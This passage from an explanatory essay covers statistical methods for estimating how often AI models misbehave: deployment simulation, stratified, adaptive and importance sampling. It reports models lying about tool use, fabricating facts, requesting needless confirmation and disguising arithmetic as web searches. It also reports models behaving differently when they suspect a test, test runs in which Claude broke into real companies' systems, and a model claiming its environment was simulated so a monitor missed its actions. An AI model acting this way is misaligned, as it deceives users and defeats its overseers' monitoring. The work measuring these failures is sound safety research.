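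A larger sample doesn't correct for leaving out conversations the tester isn't allowed to read. Suppose the sample represents 80% of a product's conversations, which fail at 6 per 100,000. If the other 20% fail at 30 per 100,000, the overall rate is 10.8 per 100,000 rather than 6. OpenAI's samples, as listed earlier, exclude temporary chats and users who withhold their data. People may well choose those settings for their more sensitive conversations, so the excluded conversations could fail at a different rate. The tester can state what share of conversations is excluded and show how the overall rate would change under different assumptions about their failure rate.

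### Simulating a release

A developer can't sample the use of a model that nobody has used yet. Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI, borrows conversations from the model already in service. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
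3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, freeze the grader's instructions for each, and count. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The simulation covers a single reply. The earlier part of each conversation still contains the old model's answers, and the user never responds to the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

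The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving harmful content and nine involving deception and similar conduct. The team forecast the rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome.

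### How good the forecasts were

Across the 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A forecast that repeats the previous model's rates therefore gets most of the ordering right. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

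The two forecasts differ more on particular kinds of misbehaviour. These rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
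| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which no extrapolation from GPT-5.2 would have shown. But it also predicted a large drop in the rate of fabricated facts, which instead rose.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave the observed count, which gives more weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). This result was largely due to three kinds. The simulation gained a lot on lies about tools, but lost about as much on fabricated facts and more than half as much on calculator hacking.

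They also report that the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. The first comparison favours the simulation because picking the kinds that changed guarantees that the no-change forecast missed each of them by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also can't know before a release which kinds those will be. Still, developers most need to know about large changes, and a no-change forecast can never predict one.

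### What the registration protected against

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day.

After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecast based on the Challenging Prompts, the hard test set discussed earlier. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Both corrections counted against the simulation:

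| Forecasts | Simulation v. no change | Simulation v. Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April 20 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the last figure shouldn't count as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. The registration was still valuable because it fixed the list of misbehaviours, the scoring rule and the measurement period (days 7 to 21 after release), so the team couldn't choose versions that suited the simulation. It also lets readers see how much the verdict depended on a few numbers.

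### Errors in the simulation and changes in use

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors after GPT-5.4's release by repeating the simulation with real GPT-5.4 conversations. The original simulation used GPT-5.2's conversations, so any difference between the two simulated rates comes from the change in conversations. Any difference between the new simulated rate and GPT-5.4's actual rate is environment error, since the conversations are the same.

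The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the live service, and has since fixed that software. The errors from the environment and from using older conversations multiply, so they can cancel out. For example, if the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be accurate despite both errors.

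A developer can measure environment error before a release by simulating the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) did this and found a median error of 1.2 for GPT-5.5. It then compared the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with the simulation of GPT-5.5, instead of with GPT-5.5's actual rates. The ratio between the two models' rates is still correct if the environment halves both, but not if it suppresses the failure more in one model than in the other.

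In that comparison, two kinds of harmful content changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for making multiple comparisons, so about one in ten comparisons would look significant even if nothing had changed.

The same card shows how hard it is to keep a measurement stable. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, after forecasting 56 for GPT-5.5. The new simulations found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so the drop probably reflects changes in the measurement more than in the models. OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against reality, so that release lacked step five of the method, which holds OpenAI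 accountable for its forecasts.

Use also changes while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that, for many kinds of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's time in service than they changed when the next model replaced it. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the instructions the model receives. Reports of a rate from a random sample should therefore include the sampling dates, and a difference between two models measured in different months may have little to do with the models. The team concluded that it should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of a longer period.

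Recent conversations don't fully represent future use, because new tools, news events and school holidays change what people ask. A more capable model may also get requests that nobody thought worth making to the old one, so they won't appear in any sample of old conversations.

### Calculator hacking

The table's worst forecast is for calculator hacking, in which ChatGPT, starting with GPT-5.1, used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations across the four releases. It is also where the method did best, since an audit of a simulation would have caught the behaviour before release.

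For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from the environment. Finding a failure takes only a few clear examples, but estimating its rate requires a simulation in which the failure's triggers appear as often as they do in ordinary use.

Auditors can also miss a failure entirely if the environment is unrealistic. In 200,000 simulated replies, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, and a rate of 1.7 would produce three or four. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, auditors might have missed it in the simulation.

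### What the audit could have missed

After GPT-5.4's release, the same kind of audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in the sample of about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to be unlikely to miss it. They assumed that the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, each one may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A kind expected to appear 20 times in the sample meets that condition, and 20 in 700,000 is about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations.

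The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the audit never misses a kind of failure with ten cases. If the audit detected only one case in four, and still needed ten detected cases to reveal a pattern, the threshold would be four times as high, at about 11 per 100,000. The invented failure, at 6 per 100,000, would be above the published threshold but below this one. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is one fairly common behaviour.

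### Finding and counting in the same sample

As described, the method looks for new kinds of misbehaviour and then counts them in the same simulated replies. This brings back the winner's curse, because a new kind is listed only if enough cases happen to turn up in those replies.

Suppose a new failure has a true rate of 3 per 100,000, the simulation contains 200,000 replies, and the audit detects a failure only if it appears at least ten times. The expected number of cases is six, so the audit usually misses the failure. In the 8% of simulations where the audit detects it, the average count is about 11, which gives a rate of 5.5 per 100,000, nearly double the true rate. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, the audit almost always detects the failure and the bias practically disappears.

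The bias doesn't affect the GPT-5.4 forecasts, because the team had fixed its list of 20 kinds of failure beforehand. For a newly discovered kind, the developer can avoid the bias by drawing another random set of conversations, generating new replies and counting failures only in those replies. Measuring again after release also provides fresh data, but too late to inform the decision to release.

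### When the model recognises a test

A rate from a simulation can also be wrong if the model recognises that it isn't talking to a real user. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it treats as real and 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. The measured rate would be 0.5% if the model recognised every simulated conversation as a test, and about 1.9% if it recognised 5% of them.

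The copy of GPT-5.2 that recognised nearly all conventional tests labelled only 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Coding agents are harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI instead has another model make up the results of the commands. To make the results realistic, it gives that model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past results, and read-only access to some live services. A model asked to pick the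 real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Newer models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. In the simulation of internal coding tasks described earlier, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original transcripts. Because a mix of models had produced the originals, OpenAI puts more weight on the comparison of transcript pairs, where the simulated one passed for real 42.6% of the time.

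This matters for the finding that Astra behaved better than Sol in that simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The 95% interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test more often. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning showed such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes suspicion a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

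### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random, had three newer models rewrite the last reply in each, and used the resulting failure rates to forecast those in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

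A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covered five models, and about 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but not to tell whether a new model fails twice as often as the last one. WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though its conversations are older than the behaviour.

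For six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A random sample of WildChat shows what volunteers typed into a chatbot in 2023 and 2024, so the results apply to current use only to the extent that current use is similar. OpenAI could check this for its own models because it had the private rates. Nobody has published the same check for another company's models.

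Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything wrong. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's program for searching out misbehaviour, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. So a search can put models in nearly the same order as a random sample, even though its rates are a poor guide to how common failures are. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, as one explanation, that common faults such as making things up determine much of a model's score on both. In that case, the agreement is little evidence that the rankings would match for the rare and serious failures that Petri was built to find.

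### Looking back through stored records

After an incident, a developer can search its stored records for others like it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In these tests, Claude was asked to break into a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. These six runs counted as three incidents because four of them attacked the same company.

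Six in 141,006 is 4.3 per 100,000, but it is unclear what that rate describes. Anthropic says only that these were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter which period, models and kinds of test the figure covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic noticed that its first review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. The first review had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, so any runs the agent overlooked were missing from both the count of incidents and the total number of runs.

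Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The number of bad runs rose by one to seven, but seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the rate from the first review.

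Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because in all seven runs Claude was instructed to attack something and lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released models. To judge how Claude behaves when a test is accidentally connected to the internet, the right denominator is the number of runs where that happened and Claude had a reason to look beyond its target. If there were 700 such runs, the rate would be 1%.

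The wider search also leaves about 472 million transcripts that the first scan set aside. If Anthropic checked 50,000 of them at random and found no incident, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 28,000 incidents among the rest. The true number is probably close to zero, because breaking into an outside system should leave the signs that the scan looked for. But this relies on the scan's sensitivity, and finding four incidents that Anthropic already knew about is a weak test of it.

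The reviewing model can fail too. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript of the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A grader usually does better with the reasoning, so an important review may need to grade the transcripts both with and without it.

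A review can only cover what the company recorded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging of flagged ones on platforms where outside contractors rated the models. To count the dangerous exchanges afterwards, Anthropic would have to grade the raw transcripts again. A company can't do this if it has deleted the transcripts or promised users not to read them.

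Some reviews search stored conversations for signs of trouble instead of for a known failure. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. Searching them is therefore efficient, but if they make up one conversation in ten, they contain only about 18% of the breaches. The rest occur in conversations where the user's mood did not seem to worsen, including any in which the model successfully deceived the user.

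## Can a targeted search give an unbiased rate?

A tester can look hardest where failures seem likely and still get an unbiased prevalence. The condition is that every conversation in the target population has a chance of selection that is known and greater than zero. The tester then weights each failure by one divided by its chance of selection. If a conversation had a 1 in 5 chance of entering the sample, a failure in it counts as five failures. With π for the chance of selection and *N* for the number of conversations in the population,

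estimated prevalence = (sum of 1/π over the failures in the sample) / *N*.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. It is unbiased because each failure in the population enters the sample with probability π and, when sampled, counts as 1/π failures. Each therefore contributes π × 1/π = 1 on average, even if the search samples its kind heavily.

Red teaming doesn't meet the condition, because nobody knows the chance that a red teamer would have written a particular prompt, and for most of what users type that chance is practically zero. The tester has to set the chances before sampling, because they can't be worked out later from the finished set of prompts.

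The tester also has to know every route by which a case could enter the sample. Patone and Zhang (2020), in *Incidence weighting estimation under bipartite incidence graph sampling*, give the example of researchers who find patients by sampling hospitals. If they pick each hospital independently with a 10% chance, a patient treated at one hospital has a 10% chance of selection, but a patient treated at two has a 19% chance. So the researchers have to ask each patient which other hospitals treated them, including those outside the sample. Similarly, if a company reviews a random 1% of all conversations and, separately, a random 20% of refund requests, each refund request has a 20.8% chance of selection and a weight of about 4.8. Other conversations have a weight of 100.

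Weighting makes even complaints usable, because a company knows which conversations led to one. It can read all of those, giving each a weight of 1, and take a random sample of the others. In the earlier example of ten million conversations, the 40 confirmed complaints would count as 40 failures, and the company would use the random sample to estimate how many failures went unreported. It can also count the index case if that is among the complaints, since it adds only one failure in ten million conversations.

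### Sampling the suspect class more heavily

The simplest design of this kind is stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. In the invented example from the start, one conversation in 1,000 belongs to a suspect class that fails 5% of the time. Suppose the product has ten million conversations in a month, and the tester samples 2,000 from the class and 20,000 from everything else:

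| | Suspect class | All other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the month | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Sampled | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Weight | 5 | 499.5 |
| Failures found | 100 | 0 |
| Estimated failures in the month | 500 | 0 |
| Contribution to prevalence, per 100,000 | 5 | 0 |

Without the weights, 100 failures in 22,000 conversations would give a rate of 455 per 100,000, about 76 times the true prevalence of 6. The weighted estimate is 5 per 100,000.

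Most of the uncertainty comes from the conversations that the search would have ignored. The 95% interval for the class's contribution is about 4.1 to 6.0 per 100,000. There were no failures among 20,000 other conversations, but by the rule of three, such conversations could still contribute up to 15 per 100,000, three times the class's contribution. The total could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 21 per 100,000.

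Reading more of the suspect class would hardly help. Reading its remaining 8,000 conversations would fix its contribution at 5.0, but would lower the top of the range only from 21 to 20. Reading 8,000 more conversations from outside the class, and again finding no failures, would lower the top to about 17.

A single failure outside the class would have counted as 499.5 failures, as much as all 100 failures inside it combined, and would have doubled the estimate. The chance of this is about 16%, because conversations outside the class fail once in 100,000. Over many repetitions the estimate averages 6, but any single sample is unlikely to come close to that, because it usually gives 5 and sometimes 10 or more.

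Stratifying is still worthwhile. The standard error is about 2.3 per 100,000, compared with 5.2 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 115,000 conversations to match that. Stratifying mostly improves the lower end of the range. A random sample of 22,000 that contained one failure would give an interval from 0.1 to 25 per 100,000.

The design works only if the tester can assign every conversation to a stratum and knows how large each stratum is. A program that uses little compute and reads only the opening messages can do the sorting. Its mistakes can make the estimate vary more from sample to sample, but they don't bias it. If it puts a fifth of the suspect class among the other conversations, for example, about 100 more failures end up there, each with a small chance of selection and a large weight.

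A search can supply the strata. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) describes a search for categories of user queries rather than single prompts. The categories are described in ordinary language and meant to be general enough to appear in real use. A tester could take such a category as the suspect class, count how many real conversations fall into it, and sample from those. The tester would use the search only to choose where to sample most heavily, and would estimate the rate from the sample.

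A grader's scores can also define strata, which makes it easier to find failures the grader missed. In the earlier example, the grader missed six failures among nearly 999,000 unflagged outputs. A random check of 2,000 of these has about a 1% chance of including any of the six. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged outputs received middling scores, and these include five of the six failures. A random check of 2,000 middling outputs has a 67% chance of catching at least one, and each failure found there has a weight of 5. The tester still has to sample some of the low-scoring outputs.

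### Following a failure to its neighbours

Stratified sampling requires the tester to name the suspect class in advance. The statistician Steven Thompson (not the Thompson of the 1952 estimator) developed a design that instead lets the sample grow around failures as they appear. He intended it for surveys of rare birds, mineral deposits and sexually transmitted diseases, where one find often means there are others nearby (Thompson 1989, *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*).

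The surveyor starts with a random sample. Whenever a sampled unit meets a condition set in advance, such as containing at least one bird, the surveyor adds all its neighbours. If any of those meet the condition, the surveyor adds their neighbours too, and continues until no new unit meets it. In Thompson's illustration, a random sample of ten squares from a region of 400 grows to a final sample of 45.

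The average over the final sample is biased, because the surveyor added units for being close to a find. Thompson's remedy uses what he calls networks. A network is a group of units that all meet the condition and are linked through their neighbours, so that drawing any one of them leads to all the others. A unit that doesn't meet the condition is a network of one. The estimate is

(1/*n*) × sum, over the *n* units in the initial random sample, of the average result in each unit's network.

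A unit in a network of *m* units has *m* chances to enter the calculation, since drawing any member brings it in. Each time, it counts for only 1/*m* of its value. These two factors cancel, so the estimate is unbiased.

As an example, take a fixed collection of 1,000 prompts. Ten of them form a network, with failure rates from 10% to 80% and an average of 30%, and the other 990 never fail. The average over the collection is 0.3%. A tester draws 100 prompts at random, runs each one many times, and explores around any prompt that fails at least 10% of the time. One of the 100 turns out to belong to the network. Exploring adds the other nine members and, say, four neighbours that never fail:

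| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average over all 113 prompts | 2.7% |
| Average over the 100 random prompts | 0.1% to 0.8%, depending on which member came up |
| Thompson's estimator (30% ÷ 100) | 0.3% |

The exploration replaces the drawn member's failure rate with the average for its network. It can't help when the random sample misses the network entirely, which happens about 35% of the time here and gives an estimate of zero.

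The four neighbours that never fail count only if they were in the original 100. Such a neighbour might also border on another network that the tester never found, which would give it a second route into the sample. *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation* (2020) notes the same problem in tracing the contacts of infected people. Tracing leads from an infected person to a healthy contact, but not back again. Nobody can calculate the healthy contact's chance of selection without knowing about all the infected people around them.

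For prompts, the difficult part is deciding what counts as a neighbour. Thompson's proof requires the tester to decide this without using the results, and if one prompt is a neighbour of another, the reverse must also be true. Two prompts could be neighbours if they come from the same template, or if a program that measures similarity of meaning puts them within a fixed distance of each other. Taking the 20 most similar prompts would not work, because one prompt can be among another's 20 most similar without the reverse being true. Variations written after a failure don't qualify either, because they aren't in the collection and no random draw could have picked them. A tester therefore needs a frozen list of prompts or stored conversations and a way to look up the neighbours of each.

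The design also adds little precision in the case testers care about most, where each conversation either fails or doesn't and only failures trigger exploration. Every member of a network with more than one conversation has then failed, so the network's average is 100%, and Thompson's estimator equals the share of failures in the initial random sample, as if the tester had never explored. Another version of the estimator, which weights each network by its chance of discovery, is more precise only if the initial sample covers a substantial part of the population, such as 100 conversations out of 1,000 rather than 20,000 out of ten million. In populations that large, exploring produces more examples of the failure, which helps developers understand and fix it, but barely improves the estimate of how common it is.

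The tester can get some benefit by exploring around draws that meet a broader condition than failure, such as a grader's score in the top 1%. Networks then contain both failures and near misses, and their averages provide information that the initial draws don't. Thompson's *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1989) also combines exploration with strata, which would let a tester sample a suspect class heavily and still explore around whatever turns up in other classes.

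### Rare outputs of a single prompt

The designs so far are ways of choosing conversations. Estimating a low failure probability for a single prompt is a separate problem. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, plain sampling takes tens of thousands of outputs for each prompt.

Importance sampling applies inverse weighting to outputs. The tester samples from an altered model that fails more often and gives each output a weight of *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability that the original model would produce exactly that text and *q* is the probability for the altered model. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing outputs, divided by the number of outputs sampled. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model fails 20% of the time, and that every failing output is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model, so its weight is 1/2,000. In 1,000 outputs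 the tester sees about 200 failures, and the estimate is 200 × (1/2,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 6% of the true rate. If the tester sampled 1,000 outputs from the original model instead, the standard error would be more than three times the true rate.

The trouble starts when the altered model raises some kinds of failure much more than others. Suppose that half of the original model's failures are direct answers to a harmful request, and that the other half are refusals followed by the same information in a story. The altered model nearly always answers directly:

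| Failing output | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.00025 |
| Refusal, then a story | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 50 |

In 99.9% of experiments with 1,000 outputs, no story appears and the estimate is about 5 in 100,000, half the true rate. In the other 0.1%, one story with a weight of 50 pushes the estimate above 5%, about 500 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these results average out to the true rate, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get about half that rate.

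*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives a formula that separates the two sources of error. If a share *r* of the altered model's outputs fail, the variance of the estimate from *n* outputs, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1/*n*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r*].

The first term is large when failures are still rare in the altered model. In the second term, χ² measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failing outputs. It is zero when they all rise by the same factor. In the story example, χ² is about 50,000, and the standard error is about 16 times the true rate, which is five times the standard error without the altered model.

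Testers often check importance sampling by looking at how much the weights vary, because a few very large weights suggest that the estimate is unreliable. This check can reveal the problem only if a heavily weighted output appears in the sample. In the 99.9% of experiments without a story, every failure has the same weight, so the check gives a perfect result even though the estimate omits half of the failure probability.

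### How well importance sampling has worked

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on five small open models and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They made the altered models by activation steering, which takes the average difference in a model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples and adds it at each step as the model writes. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' word choices or return to the original model after the first few words. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

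Their estimates from 1,000 weighted outputs per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain outputs. They also tested for two kinds of misbehaviour, flattering agreement with the user and making things up, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

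The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, where a more efficient method matters most. If a request has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 plain outputs contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no failure. A request with a true probability of 1 in 20,000 would therefore enter the comparison only if at least one of its 10,000 outputs happened to fail, and its plain estimate would be at least double the true value. Some of their weighted estimates, including one of about 5 in a trillion, are far too low to check by plain sampling.

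Even an exact failure probability for one prompt is little help in estimating the rate for the class it belongs to. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more harmful. For the model Phi-4, a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about 1 in a million, but one rewording had an estimated probability of 19%. This was the highest of 25 estimates, so the winner's curse may have inflated it. But when the researchers ran the rewordings with the highest estimates, without weighting, harmful answers did appear after fewer attempts.

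Steering the model requires access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The method also requires the probability of each output under both models. Outsiders who can only send prompts and read replies therefore can't use it. Its estimates include the grader's false alarms, as estimates from plain sampling do.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, published in September 2026, goes further by training the altered model. Training rewards the model for getting closer to the failure and penalizes it for moving away from the original model. The penalty's strength changes with the observed spread of the weights. Unlike steering, this method doesn't need examples of the failure, but it does need a numerical signal that improves smoothly as the model gets closer to one.

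The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could estimate by other means, some as low as one in a billion. Most were simple, such as whether a particular word appears when the small model GPT-2 continues a story. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, about 1,100 weighted outputs were typically enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training each altered model took another 38,400 outputs, so the method saves outputs only when the event is rare. For a combination of three common words that appeared in 0.66% of outputs, plain sampling needed about 150 times fewer outputs.

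The savings were also smaller when three words could appear in any order than when the order was fixed, because the event could happen in more ways. Real failures, such as an agent deleting important data, can happen in many more ways than that. The penalty can't recover a kind of failure that the training signal doesn't capture, and the paper warns that the observed weights can't be used to confirm that the altered model covers kinds of failure nobody has seen.

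Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe version of a model, but without weighting. It blends the two models' scores for each next word, measures how often various blends fail, and extends the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, it needed up to 30 times fewer outputs to match plain sampling at separating harmful requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it wouldn't. A method can separate these requests well and still get the rates wrong. The estimates also aren't guaranteed to be unbiased, since the trend may not continue all the way to the original model.

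### A lower bound to guide the search

In June 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced a related calculation called the "propensity bound". According to *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown recruitment page that describes the lab's work, it is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses match a plain-language description. Transluce used it to train programs that find failures in open models by writing realistic prompts. Among other things, these programs found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

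If such a program is rewarded only when the model fails, it may never receive a reward while searching for a rare failure. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains that Transluce samples from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward. A prompt that raises the chance of failure from one in a billion to one in a million can then earn a reward even though no failure has appeared.

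A lower bound has an advantage over an estimate when the proposal model misses a kind of failure, because the bound becomes less informative but stays correct. Such bounds usually rely on the fact that the average of the logarithms of several numbers is never more than the logarithm of the numbers' average. If a proposal model produces only failing outputs, the average of log(*p*/*q*) over those outputs can't exceed the logarithm of the true failure probability. In the example with direct answers and stories, a proposal model that produced only direct answers, in the same proportions as the original model, would give a bound of 5 in 100,000, which is half the true probability and therefore still a correct lower bound.

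The bound still applies to one prompt at a time. Schwettmann says these searches find situations that may elicit a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in the real world. To estimate that, she suggests measuring behaviour on real user data, or building realistic simulated users to compare models.

### Rare prompts

To estimate prevalence, the tester also has to account for rare prompts. Importance sampling over prompts requires the probability of each prompt in real use, which nobody can calculate. The methods above avoid this problem for outputs because a language model assigns a probability to every text it might write.

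Researchers can get around this problem by inventing a distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program called RareTrap. The program draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and uses the vocabulary of a small language model, the surrogate, to turn them into a string of 40 word fragments. It then sends this string to the model under test. RareTrap needs only prompts and replies, so it works on commercial models.

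RareTrap reaches rare failures in stages instead of by weighting. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write more than 20,000 tokens (word fragments), it started with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies exceeded 878 tokens. RareTrap then made small changes to the prompts behind those replies and kept a changed prompt only if its reply also exceeded 878 tokens. It repeated this step with the longest tenth of the new group, which exceeded 1,719 tokens, and again with the longest tenth of the next, which exceeded 8,118. In the final group, 33.5% of replies exceeded 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the shares gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The method used 3,700 replies. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one case.

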